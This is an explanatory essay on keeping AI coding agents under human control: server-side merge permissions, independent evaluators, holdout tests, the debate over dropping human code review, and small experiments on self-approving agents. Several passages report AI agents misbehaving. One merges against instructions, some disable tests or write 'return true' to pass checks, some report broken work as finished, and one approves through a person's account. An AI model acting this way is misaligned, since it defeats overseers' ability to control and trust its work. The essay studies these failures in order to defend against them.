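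Duncan Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, an app built mostly by agents. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) counts 2,364 commits (recorded changes) in the app's first 108 days, 1,551 of which name a model as co-author. His instructions told agents never to merge, but one merged a change on 24 September. Four days later he enforced the rule through a permission on the server, and by 17 November no agent had merged again.

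This is one incident in one repository, and seven weeks without another is weak evidence on its own. Whelk had one such merge in its first 66 days, so a gap that long would be about as likely as not even if Grazier had changed nothing. Better evidence is that the server now returns `permission_denied` when an agent tries to merge. By comparison, Grazier told his agents in August to write no comments in the code, but he left that rule as a sentence in a file, and seven weeks later there were about 1,200 new comments.

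Grazier approves every change to Whelk himself, so the project is not unattended. He uses server permissions to keep a person involved. A team with an unattended loop would use the same permissions to make sure no change skips the gates.

Server rules apply only once someone turns them on. On GitHub, a failing check doesn't stop a merge unless an administrator has marked it as required, and no check is required by default. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Agent Governance*, tested this in a throwaway repository with one check that always failed. GitHub's documented auto-merge command merged the pull request in two seconds. After he added a rule requiring the check, the same command waited.

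GitHub's *About protected branches* describes other settings that matter when agents can write to a repository. An administrator can choose which app must report the result of a required check, and GitHub then won't merge based on a result from any other account. Administrators are exempt from the rules by default, so a team should turn off that exemption and avoid giving an agent administrator credentials. The team can also require someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version, so that authors can't approve their own final edits.

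A team can name code owners for particular files and require an owner's approval for any change to them. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that GitHub reads the list of owners from the branch the change would be merged into, so a pull request can't alter the list that applies to it. GitHub also advises teams to name an owner for the list itself. One owner's approval is enough even if the list names several. A team that wants more than one approval can use a newer rule. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two approvals from the security team for changes to authentication files.

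GitHub places further limits on its Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. According to GitHub, the agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the change can't approve it either, which keeps people from using the agent to write changes and then reviewing those changes themselves. GitHub requires a person to review and merge the result, which rules out an unattended loop in the strict sense.

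GitHub is less strict about the model that reviews code. By default, Copilot's reviews are only comments and don't count towards the required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can now let Copilot's approvals count. A repository's administrators can limit this to certain files, and GitHub cancels the approval if anyone pushes a new commit.

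These rules guarantee that the approval applies to the current version of the change, but they reveal little about its quality. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's estimates that the most thorough of three settings caught 67% of issues in its tests and the cheapest caught 57%. A model that misses a third of the issues can be useful as an extra reviewer but is a weak replacement for the other gates.

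### An evaluator with its own identity

If the agent can edit the file that defines a check, a pass may mean only that the code passed the edited version, even if the check is required. A team can avoid this by keeping the check in another repository, where the agent has no write access.

GitHub supports this through required workflows. A workflow is a file of steps for a server to run, and an organisation's administrators choose which workflow to require and which repository it comes from. GitHub's *Requiring workflows with Repository Rules is generally available* (2023) explains that they can take it from a particular branch, tag or commit. A commit is the strictest choice because the workflow file then stays the same until an administrator changes the rule. GitHub also ignores any filters that would limit the workflow to certain branches or folders, so it runs on every pull request the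 rule covers.

An evaluator like this guarantees that a known version of the check ran on a clean machine and that the verdict came from an account the agent can't use, but not that the check is any good. It also has to run the agent's code, which is risky. GitHub warns that running workflows without approval may let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access or reach the repository's secrets, so by default workflows on Copilot's changes wait until a person approves them. An unattended loop has no one to give that approval, so its evaluator should hold no passwords and have permission only to read the code and report a result.

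Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes an agent that changes code across thousands of software components. The agent can read the relevant code, edit files and run checks called verifiers. It runs in a container with few other programs and almost no access to other systems, and it can't push code. Other software pushes the code, and no pull request opens if a verifier has failed.

The verifiers start automatically according to what a component contains. For example, a `pom.xml` file means the component uses the Java build tool Maven, so the Maven verifier runs. The agent has one general verification tool and doesn't see the commands behind it. The tool returns either a short success message or the most relevant errors. Spotify's main reasons for this design were to save space in the context window and make the agent more predictable, and it treats the added security as a side benefit.

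After the verifiers run, a language model compares the change with the original request. Spotify added this judge because some agents did things nobody had asked for, such as disabling unreliable tests. The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects itself in half of those, so roughly one session in eight stays blocked. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so some of the blocked sessions may have contained good work.

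### Holdout checks

An agent that can't change a check may still be able to read it, and may then write code that handles the tested cases and little else. A holdout check prevents this by keeping the cases hidden while the agent works. SWE-bench hides its tests this way, and StrongDM's team uses hidden scenarios for a similar purpose.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example has records of thousands of real refunds, with the correct amount for each. The team puts 20 of them in the ordinary test suite, where the agent can study them, and stores 200 others in a repository the agent has no credentials for. When the agent opens a pull request, a separate service runs the new code on the 200 hidden refunds and reports only a pass or a fail.

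If a fault affects 1 refund in 100, the chance that at least one of 200 randomly chosen cases reveals it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. For a fault that affects 1 refund in 1,000, the chance is about 18%. A pass is therefore good evidence that the code works beyond the examples the agent saw, but rare faults can still get through.

A holdout check also becomes less reliable with use. Every detailed error message reveals something about the hidden cases, and after enough attempts the agent's code may fit those cases better than it fits real refunds. Reporting only pass or fail slows this down, and the team can occasionally replace the cases. But a bare "fail" gives the agent little information about what to fix, unlike the explanatory messages that Böckeler and Forestwalk use. A reasonable compromise is to write detailed messages for the visible checks and keep the holdout for the final decision.

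Kenny takes a related precaution with products that contain an AI agent. The agent that develops the product has access to the expected answers, so the agent inside the product starts a fresh conversation with only the tools the product provides. If the two shared a context window, the product might pass its test using information that no user would supply.

### One change through the whole set-up

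Suppose the shop combines these protections and asks an agent to add partial refunds. The shop keeps its gates in a separate repository, and software grants the approval under a written policy, as in Claude Ship.

| Step | Whose credentials | Which version of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the code and runs the tests | The agent's, which allow it to write to one side branch | The agent's own copy, for feedback only |
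| The agent pushes its branch and opens a pull request | The agent's | The server's current rules, including the list of protected files |
| The evaluator runs the gates | The evaluator's, which allow it to read code and report results | A fixed commit in the gates repository |
| The holdout service tries the hidden refunds | The service's own | The current hidden set |
| The approval software applies the policy | The approver's, which the agent can't use | The policy on the main branch |
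| The merge queue tests the change again and merges it | The server's | The same fixed commit of the gates |

Suppose the agent's code rounds some amounts the wrong way. The visible tests pass on the agent's machine and again when the evaluator runs them. The holdout service finds refunds that are off by a cent and reports a failure, so the server blocks the merge. The agent gets no details, so it has to look for the fault itself. It corrects the rounding and pushes again, and all the checks run again. If the team has turned on the setting, the server also cancels any approval that the approval software gave the earlier version.

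The merge queue is meant to catch changes that pass their checks individually but fail when combined. According to GitHub, it runs the required checks on each change together with the latest main branch and any changes ahead of it in the queue.

Teams can easily mistake which version of a check applies. GitHub takes the list of code owners from the main branch in this example, but Copilot's code review reads its instructions from the branch with the changes. GitHub says this lets developers test new instructions before merging them. A team that lets Copilot's approvals count should give those instruction files a human owner.

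None of the software accounts in the table should be able to administer the repository, because an administrator can change the rules. They also should not have permission to write administration settings, because GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced a way for programs with that permission to change the settings of Copilot's reviewer.

### How a team changes a gate

Sometimes the gate is wrong, or the requirement behind it has changed. Suppose the shop's bank starts requiring a fraud check on every refund. The check takes about 50 milliseconds, so refunds no longer meet the 200-millisecond limit. The agent tries to speed up the rest of the code but fails, so it leaves its pull request open and writes a separate proposal to change the gate, with its measurements attached.

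The proposal has to be separate so that the owner can judge the new limit without also judging the new code. Kenny forbids his agents to change part of the product and the measure of that part in the same round, because an agent that did both would be grading its own work. Grazier has a similar rule for decisions in general. An agent that needs a decision adds a single concrete question to the task, the task moves to Grazier's queue, and the agent may not write the answer.

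A named person then decides. For the shop this might be the head of payments, who knows whether customers will mind a slower refund. The owner can accept the new limit, refuse it or ask for a narrower change, and then records the decision next to the gate:

```text
Gate: response time for refunds
Change: 95% within 260 ms instead of 200 ms; other requests stay at 200 ms
Reason: the bank now requires a fraud check, which takes about 50 ms
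Evidence: 1,000 recorded refunds, 95% of them finished within 243 ms
Proposed by: billing agent
Decided by: head of payments
Review again: 1 March
```

Before the new version takes effect, the team should run it on the faulty variants that the old version caught, in case the edit has loosened something else. An organisation on GitHub can also run a new required workflow in "evaluate" mode first, which shows the results without blocking merges. An administrator then points the rule at the new commit, and the agent's original pull request runs again under the new limit. The record is useful later, when someone wonders why refunds have a looser limit than everything else. Copilot's cloud agent helps by linking to its session log in each commit message.

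Urgent repairs need a procedure too. If a gate's reference data goes out of date overnight, an agent might correct it in minutes if it were allowed to, but the repair and every change the gate is blocking have to wait for the owner. A team can reduce the delay by naming a second owner. GitHub also lets administrators list people who may bypass a rule, which is useful in an emergency if those people record why they did it.

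### What the protections cost

These rules need maintenance. A required check must match the name of a job in the repository, and if someone renames the job, every merge there stops until an administrator edits the rule. Mikhalev looks after more than 100 repositories alone, with agents that wrote most of the 3,072 commits under his name in thirty days. He requires neither checks nor reviews, because he would have to keep the checks' names current in every repository and has no second person to do the reviews. Small businesses have the same difficulty separating duties in their accounts. Mikhalev instead built a workflow for merging updates to outside libraries that starts only after their verification has finished.

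The extra test runs can also add up. When checks are required, GitHub's default is to make each branch be up to date with the main branch before it merges. If ten agents have pull requests ready at once, the first merge puts the other nine out of date, the second puts eight out of date, and so on, for up to 45 extra runs of the whole suite (9 + 8 + … + 1). A merge queue avoids most of these runs because it usually tests each change once, together with the changes ahead of it.

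The main drawback of Whelk's approach is how much of Grazier's time it takes. He works on one branch at a time, keeps each change under 1,500 hand-written lines, and forbids his agents to propose ways for him to check less. He accepts that the project can move only as fast as he can read, which he thinks is right for software that will hold people's private data. An unattended loop doesn't need a person's time for ordinary changes, but someone still has to decide on changes to the gates. If agents propose dozens of those a week, the owner becomes the bottleneck and may start approving them without reading them closely.

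## The arguments for and against letting checks replace human reading

An owner who approves changes to the gates without reading them closely adds little protection. In *The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026, Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that human review of agents' code has already become this kind of formality. He claims that agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. He reports no new experiment, so his case depends on the studies he cites and on how well they apply to coding agents.

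### Monperrus's case

Monperrus lists four purposes of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge of the code, and keeping the team aware of changes. He claims that agents can serve all four at lower cost than people. He also thinks human review of an agent's code provides little assurance, because the code looks plausible, the tests pass, and most reviewers approve it rather than make the effort to read it thoroughly. Agents also write more code than people can read, so the review queue keeps growing.

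In his proposal, a change merges once it has a sign-off that combines test coverage, a security scan, a style report and the reasoning of a reviewing agent. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. His position is more moderate than his title, since he mainly objects to requiring a human to read every change.

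### Whether agents can do a reviewer's job

Style is the easiest part of code review to automate, and linters have handled much of it for years. On defects, Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, where the best score rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. OpenAI found faulty tests in one version of the benchmark. SWE-bench also measures a different skill from review, because it gives the agent a description of the problem to fix, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described.

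Monperrus's evidence on reviewing comes from systems published in 2022 and 2023. Models have improved a lot since then, so these studies probably understate what agents can do now. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites later research in which trained critic models caught more bugs than unaided people, though the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Monperrus is also wrong to call agent reviews deterministic, since most model-based checks can give different verdicts on the same change.

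He would have agents spread knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation at each merge. He admits that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. He also says agents can keep the team aware of changes, but he gives no separate argument for this.

### How much human reviewers find

Monperrus supports the claim that people are poor at finding bugs by citing *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a short summary of a talk about experience at Microsoft. It reports that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, while at least half concern long-term maintainability. In an earlier Microsoft study, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli similarly found that 78 of the 570 comments they classified (14%) were about defects,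 mostly simple slips in logic.

Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the share of review comments that identify defects is different from the share of defects that reviewers find. A reviewer who finds every bug but also makes many remarks about naming would have a low share of comments about defects. If each review has four comments and each comment has an independent 15% chance of pointing to a defect, about 48% of reviews (1 − 0.85^4) would include at least one such comment. Measuring what reviewers miss would require knowing how many defects the code contained, which can't be worked out from the 15% figure.

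The blog post also cites a book's estimate that a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes, but only in the first hour of the day and at no more than about 50 lines per ten minutes. If that is right, human review is effective in small amounts. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments began to fall noticeably once a review covered 20 or more files, which is compatible with this.

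Monperrus also cites the Microsoft talk when he says that reviews of agent-written code become rubber stamps. The talk is from 2015, so it can't show how people review code from today's agents. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that studies disagree on whether human oversight of agents is weakening.

His figures for the time spent on review don't match all of his sources either. He says developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and cites *Modern Code Review*, a study of Google based on interviews, a survey and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. That study measured an average of 3.2 hours a week, or about 8% of a 40-hour week. The median review at Google took under four hours from start to finish, while Czerwonka and colleagues report about 24 hours. All 44 developers in the Google survey agreed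 that code review was valuable overall, but only two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

The older studies support a weaker claim than Monperrus's. They found that much of what reviewers write has little to do with bugs, and that review can be slow. Neither finding shows that people miss most of the bugs that get past automated checks, which is what matters when a team decides whether to stop reading code.

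### The capacity argument

The argument that human review doesn't scale can be made with arithmetic alone. Suppose agents produce 40 changes a day, each takes 30 minutes to read, and the team has eight hours a day for reading, perhaps one hour from each of eight people. The team can read 16 changes a day, so the queue grows by 24. After 20 working days, 480 changes are waiting, and a change added to the end of the queue will wait 30 working days.

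*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an interview study in which one participant reported that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 50 lines per ten minutes, reading that much code would take 33 to 67 hours a week, and nobody can sustain that pace for more than about an hour a day.

According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), a team with a queue like this can add capacity to verify changes, slow the agents down, or lower its standards. In the example, that would mean finding 20 reading hours a day, limiting the agents to 16 changes a day, or spending 12 minutes on each change. The last option is the easiest to drift into because nobody has to announce it. Osmani would mostly add capacity through automated checks.

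By this calculation, the team can't read every change, but it could read 16 a day, and the queue would stop growing if software approved the other 24. Even Entropic Thoughts' author, who would give up every other quality measure before code review, would be tempted to leave code unread beyond about 300 lines per developer per day and focus on the most important lines. The disagreement is then about which changes people should read and whether the checks are good enough for the rest.

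### Checks cover only what someone specified

Suppose the online shop has just promised one large customer that refunds will use the exchange rate from the day of purchase. The promise is in a contract, but nobody has added it to the specification. An agent writes refund code that uses the rate on the day of the refund. The code passes the visible tests and the hidden tests based on old refunds, since none of those refunds reflect the new promise. The head of payments could spot the mistake in a minute by reading the code.

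The usual reply is that the team should write the rule down so that a check can apply it to every later change. A human reader has to know the rule and remember it each time, and a colleague who has never seen the contract would approve the code too.

Zietsman (2026) makes this reply in *The Specification as Quality Gate* and reports a small test of it. He planted bugs in short Python functions and wrote an executable scenario (a test phrased as an example of correct behaviour) for each one. The scenarios caught every bug, including some that AI reviewers missed. But he wrote the scenarios knowing where the bugs were, so the result is weak evidence of how many rules a real team would think to write down.

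Monperrus partly concedes the objection by keeping human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This exception could be large in a company where many requirements are unwritten. It is also hard to automate, because software can flag any change to the billing folder for human review, but it can't detect that a change breaks an agreement it has no record of.

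People may be able to find such gaps without reading the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that agents should produce whatever makes their work easy to judge, such as a short account of how a data pipeline handles missing values. In the shop's case, one sentence saying that refunds use today's exchange rate would be enough for the head of payments to spot the gap. This depends on the agent describing its code accurately and mentioning the assumption that matters.

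### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A test suite is a fair guide to quality when programmers write code for users and then run the tests, but a worse one when an agent keeps editing until the tests pass. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a Stanford Law School essay about StrongDM's team, describes a crude case in which the team's agents wrote `return true`, a line that does none of the work but passes a test whose expected answer is "true".

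In a hypothetical example, agents submit 120 changes, of which 96 are right and 24 are wrong. The gates pass all the right changes and 4 of the wrong ones, so 4% of the 100 changes that pass are wrong. The agents then rework the 20 rejected changes until they pass too. The gates and their pass rates are the same whether the agents fix the real faults or only find ways to satisfy the gates, but 4 of the 120 merged changes (about 3%) are wrong in the first case and 24 (20%) in the second.

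Monperrus doesn't discuss this problem. A defender of unattended loops could point to hidden tests, which are harder for an agent to optimize for, and to gates that measure different things, since a trick that satisfies one will often fail another. The defender could add that human approval can also become a target, because an agent can learn to write code that reviewers like. These replies are reasonable, but they hold only if the agent can't learn much about the hidden tests from its failures. Experiments are needed to establish how often agents game their checks.

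### Shared errors

When one model writes code and another approves it, the second may have the same gaps in its knowledge. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss exactly the same faults. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, though how close is uncertain.

Zietsman's tests suggest when models share a gap. In every run, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early. This went against his hypothesis, and he concluded that the danger does not lie in familiar bugs. He then planted bugs that break the conventions of a specialised field, and removed comments that would have revealed the correct rule. In five runs, Claude never noticed that a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. Each time, it questioned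 an assumption about sorting instead and called the code correct.

In a third test, Zietsman had four AI reviewers look for five more bugs of this kind. One bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught it in all five runs, and the other three reviewers missed it every time. Another bug broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and all four missed it in every run.

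Monperrus expects shared errors to be a problem, particularly for security, and proposes several independent reviewers that must agree before a change merges. A majority vote would have accepted the fuel bug by three to one, but letting any one reviewer block the change would have stopped it. Neither rule would have caught the diagnosis bug, and giving more reviewers the power to block changes also produces more false alarms.

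Zietsman's tests are very small, and he chose the bugs to suit his hypothesis. Two of the four reviewers were built on Anthropic models. Because he planted the bugs, the results show what the reviewers didn't know, but they don't measure how often a model makes a mistake and then overlooks it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review worked differently for Claude and Codex, so the problem may vary by model.

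Monperrus argues that human review loses its value as an independent check once an agent writes the code. This seems backwards, because a person's mistakes are likely to differ more from an agent's than another agent's would. However, the person may be less likely to notice problems in a long and plausible change. Fixed-code checks are also independent of the author model if the agent didn't write them, and they can't be manipulated by instructions hidden in the code. Monperrus acknowledges that such instructions could manipulate a reviewing agent and that nobody has a complete defence.

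### A team that no longer understands its system

Osmani uses "comprehension debt" to mean the gap between how much code exists and how much anyone understands. Tests can keep passing while this gap widens, so a team may notice it only when something breaks and nobody knows where to look. Osmani reports that Dex Horthy ran a fully automated factory for about four months without anyone reading its code, and that finding a major failure then took painstaking manual debugging.

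*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes experimental research by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the work without the agent, they lost most of their early advantage. A team would face the same situation if its agents failed during an outage.

Monperrus would reply that agents can explain any part of the code on demand. This should often be enough, and an explanation written for the problem at hand may be better than a colleague's memory of a review six months ago. The explanation is less helpful when the agent misunderstands the fault, because somebody then has to judge it. Reading code is one way people learn to do this. Czerwonka and colleagues found that authors judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the code was new to the reviewer,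 and about 67% by their third review of it.

A team can keep some understanding of its code without reading every line. Osmani recommends reading a plan of about 200 lines before the agent starts, which takes much less time than working out the same decisions from 2,000 lines of finished code. Reading the plan won't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out, but the team will at least know how the system is supposed to work.

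### Who answers for harm

Stanford Law School's essay asks who would be liable if an access system failed because of an error in code that no person had seen: the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. The essay argues that product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties all developed for software that people had looked at. It doesn't analyze any statute or court case, so it does little to establish that the law has a gap.

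The essay also raises a problem with disclosure. A vendor could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it, and it scored above the vendor's threshold, but the customer would have no accepted standard for judging whether that score was high enough. The contract would probably still contain the "as is" clause that vendors have used for decades.

Monperrus replies that regulated code should still have a named person responsible for it. He thinks ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, because a reviewer can't easily answer them by reading one change. A company can also make someone responsible for the gates, much as a factory manager is responsible for products that nobody inspected one by one. That settles who is responsible inside the company, but a court or a customer may not accept it.

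Requiring a human signature doesn't guarantee that a person has made a judgment. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial start-up that required a review by someone other than the author. In 71 of the 263 merges under the rule (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the tech lead's account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also cites research that compared 41 government policies on human oversight with what is known about how people work with computers. That research found that people generally couldn't perform the roles the policies gave them.

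*Where Accountability Lives* (2026) distinguishes whether a process requires a check from whether a person performs it. An automated gate can be compulsory while human review is optional, or the other way round. For accountability, a team would want a reviewer with the time and knowledge to judge the change and the power to block it. If the team can't provide one, it is more honest to record that software approved the change.

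### Osmani's middle position

Osmani would decide loop by loop which work people read, and would give a loop only as much autonomy as the team can easily and reliably verify. The check has to be easy to run, run often, give an immediate answer, and be hard to fake, and its standard must not drift over time. A loop that translates the payroll program and compares 10,000 payslips with the old version's could qualify, but one that redesigns the refund policy could not, because no check can determine whether the new policy is good.

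Horthy also prefers short loops. His rule of thumb is that an agent works well for three to ten steps and starts to lose track after twenty. This is one practitioner's estimate, and it may soon be out of date as models improve. The underlying point is more durable, because mistakes are easier to find in a short piece of work.

This seems a better starting point than reading everything or reading nothing, but it has a weakness. In *Agentic Code Quality*, Osmani writes that people further down the line should step in only when the automated guardrails break. If a gate wrongly passes a fault, nobody would know to step in. The team would therefore need to read some changes that have passed every check, and estimate which ones are worth the time.

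### When reading pays

A simple comparison of costs gives a rule for when to read a change that has passed all the gates. Let *p* be the chance that the change is still wrong, *c* the chance that a reader would catch the fault, *L* the loss if the fault goes live, and *r* the cost of reading the change.

Without a reader, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a reader, the team always pays *r*, and it still suffers the loss when the change is wrong and the reader misses the fault. The expected cost is then *r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. Reading is cheaper when

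*r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Suppose *p* is 0.04, as in the example of the 100 changes that passed the gates, and a reader catches 30% of the faults that remain. Reading takes half an hour at $100 an hour, so *r* is $50. If a fault would cost $2,000, reading saves 0.04 × 0.3 × $2,000 = $24 on average, less than the $50 it costs. If a fault would cost $50,000, reading saves $600 on average and is worthwhile. Reading breaks even when a fault would cost $50 / (0.04 × 0.3), or about $4,200.

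The break-even point changes a lot with the two probabilities. The table gives the loss above which a $50 reading pays for itself.

| Chance that the change is wrong | Reader catches 10% | Reader catches 30% | Reader catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $16,700 | $8,300 |
| 4% | $12,500 | $4,200 | $2,100 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $1,700 | $800 |

Monperrus says that human review has already stopped being worthwhile, but he gives no figures. Under this rule, there is no single point at which that happens. Better gates lower *p*, and they may also lower *c* because the remaining faults are harder to see, but a large enough *L* can still justify a reader. The rule also ranks changes when reading time is short, so the team with 16 slots a day should use them on the changes with the highest *p* × *c* × *L*, assuming all take equally long to read.

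*r* is the easiest of the four terms to estimate, although it should include the cost of delay and of any needless edits the reader asks for. The chance that a merged change is wrong is much harder to estimate, particularly in an unattended loop. Teams also rarely know what share of faults their readers catch.

To apply the rule, a team needs only the product of *p* and *c*, which it can estimate by reading a random sample of changes that passed the gates. If readers find real faults in 6 of 500 changes, the product is about 1.2%. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.55% to 2.6%, which puts the break-even loss between $1,900 and $9,100. At $50 each, the 500 readings would cost $25,000. People may also read more carefully when they know it is an audit, which would raise the estimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing a human gate by introducing the failures it is supposed to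 stop, which would give a separate estimate of *c*.

The loss is probably the least certain term, because a few rare disasters can dominate the average. Suppose 99 out of 100 faults in the refund code cost $500 each and the other one costs $1 million. The average is then about $10,500, well above the break-even point of $4,200, but a team that had seen only ordinary faults would put it at $500 and stop reading. The average over all faults is too high, however, if readers mostly catch the cheap ones. *L* should then be the average loss from the faults they would catch, and the simple logic errors that Bird and Bacchelli found in review comments may not be the expensive ones. The rule also leaves out what the team learns by reading, which is a reason to read somewhat more than the rule implies.

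## Experiments on agents that judge or can change their own checks

An agent can get a bad change accepted in at least three ways. It can misjudge its work and report a broken refund feature as finished. It can fit the visible tests too closely, so that the feature handles the 20 refunds in the test suite and few others. Or it can alter a test so that the broken feature passes. Each fault needs a different protection, and researchers have run experiments on all three. Most of these experiments are small or artificial, and some used outdated models.

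### Agents that approve their own work

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent the goal of getting more visitors to sign up on a website. The agent could edit the landing page, the marketing text and the steps a visitor goes through. In each cycle, it proposed one change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the site went back to the last accepted version.

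The visitors were simulated. A program calculated how many visitors in a fixed group would sign up, based on four features of the site: whether it had a clear prompt to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. It used the same random numbers throughout a run, so any fall in sign-ups came from the agent's change rather than chance.

The experiment depended on the agent having no access to this program. Park and Choi ran the agent and the program in separate containers, on networks with no route between them, and the program could read the website's files but not change them. Each run could start only after a test showed that the host machine could fetch a secret string from the program's side and the agent could not. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every cycle and never found it.

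They compared three evaluators:

- Under self-approval, the loop accepted any change if the agent had edited files and given a reason.
- A judge model, stronger than the agent, read the complete files, the latest change and its own past verdicts, but not the number of sign-ups. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions can put visitors off.
- The outside evaluator accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

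Each of the three evaluators controlled three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The site began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates that Park and Choi report.

| | Self-approval | Judge model | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
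| Unhelpful changes accepted, of 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Helpful changes rejected, of 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average sign-ups at the best point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Average sign-ups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

Self-approval therefore ended 19% below its best result. In one of these runs, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, mostly through a rewritten landing page. The agent then added text about other users, an email box and a customer's testimonial. All three are common marketing advice, but each reduced sign-ups, and the run ended at 91.

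The judge model wrongly accepted a restyled landing page that lost 23 sign-ups and wrongly rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16. Overall, it accepted 5 of 8 helpful changes and 4 of 10 unhelpful ones. With so few changes, that difference could easily be chance, so the judge may not have been able to tell helpful changes from unhelpful ones at all.

A judge like this would also do worse as a loop runs out of easy improvements. Suppose 90% of changes are unhelpful and the judge still accepts 40% of those and 62.5% of the helpful ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it would accept 360 unhelpful and about 63 helpful ones, so 85% of the accepted changes would be unhelpful, compared with 44% in the experiment.

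Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task in which it could see success in the files, because the site had to meet five written requirements, such as having exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge now accepted no unhelpful changes, while half of the changes accepted under self-approval were still unhelpful. This suggests that the judge had previously lacked information more than ability. It also suggests that Claude Code's goal command, whose evaluator reads only the conversation, should work well for goals such as passing the tests, but not for goals such as making a checkout that customers like.

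Preventing misjudgment therefore requires an evaluator with access to the result itself, and a stronger model is not a substitute. The evaluator's feedback may not need to include more than a verdict. When Park and Choi removed the numbers from the outside evaluator's feedback and left only "accepted" or "rejected", the runs ended with an average of 110.0 sign-ups instead of 113.0. This result, from only three runs, is mildly encouraging for holdout checks that report only a pass or a fail.

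The study is a pilot with one agent model, and some of its results follow from the design. The outside evaluator accepted no unhelpful changes because its rule forbade them. Park and Choi chose how much each feature of the site mattered, and the judge couldn't have known their choices. They also changed their definition of an error. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes that left sign-ups exactly the same, and by that definition no evaluator made any errors. Counting harmful changes makes more sense, but it would have been better to settle the definition beforehand.

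The outside evaluator could also reward the wrong outcome. When the agent removed email verification, sign-ups rose, and the rule counted this as progress. The judge model reasonably flagged that the site would only collect more unverified accounts.

Agents also misjudge their own work on ordinary programming tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs but solved the problem in only 44% of them. The other 56% were silent misses, which are wrong changes that the agent submits as complete. An independent test run would catch many of these if the tests cover the fault.

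### Agents that fit the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can be wrong with a program that passes its visible tests. The benchmark has 30 programs for agents to build, from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a specification and visible tests that mostly try one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check table joins and row grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, and the reference version of each program passes both the visible and hidden tests.

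Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. Their scores on the hidden tests were lower and varied much more. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones. Weaker models had larger gaps. Running the loop for longer didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One of the three loop designs was the simple kind that Zhao and colleagues credit to Huntley.

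The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile (the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed) and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 8 points for every doubling. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it poorly predicts the gap for any one project. Still, the worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for some over 25,000, where the agent passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones.

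Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual research term for getting a high score without doing the intended task. The term seems too broad here. Some agents did write code that served only the tests, but others probably built each feature in good faith and failed to make them work together. A customer would be equally unhappy with either result, and a holdout check can catch both without anyone establishing what the agent was trying to do.

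*SpecBench* also gives a reason to choose the hidden cases carefully. If the online shop's 200 hidden refunds are all as simple as the 20 visible ones, they will miss many of these faults. The shop should include combinations, such as a partial refund on a discounted order paid for in another currency.

### Tests that contradict the request

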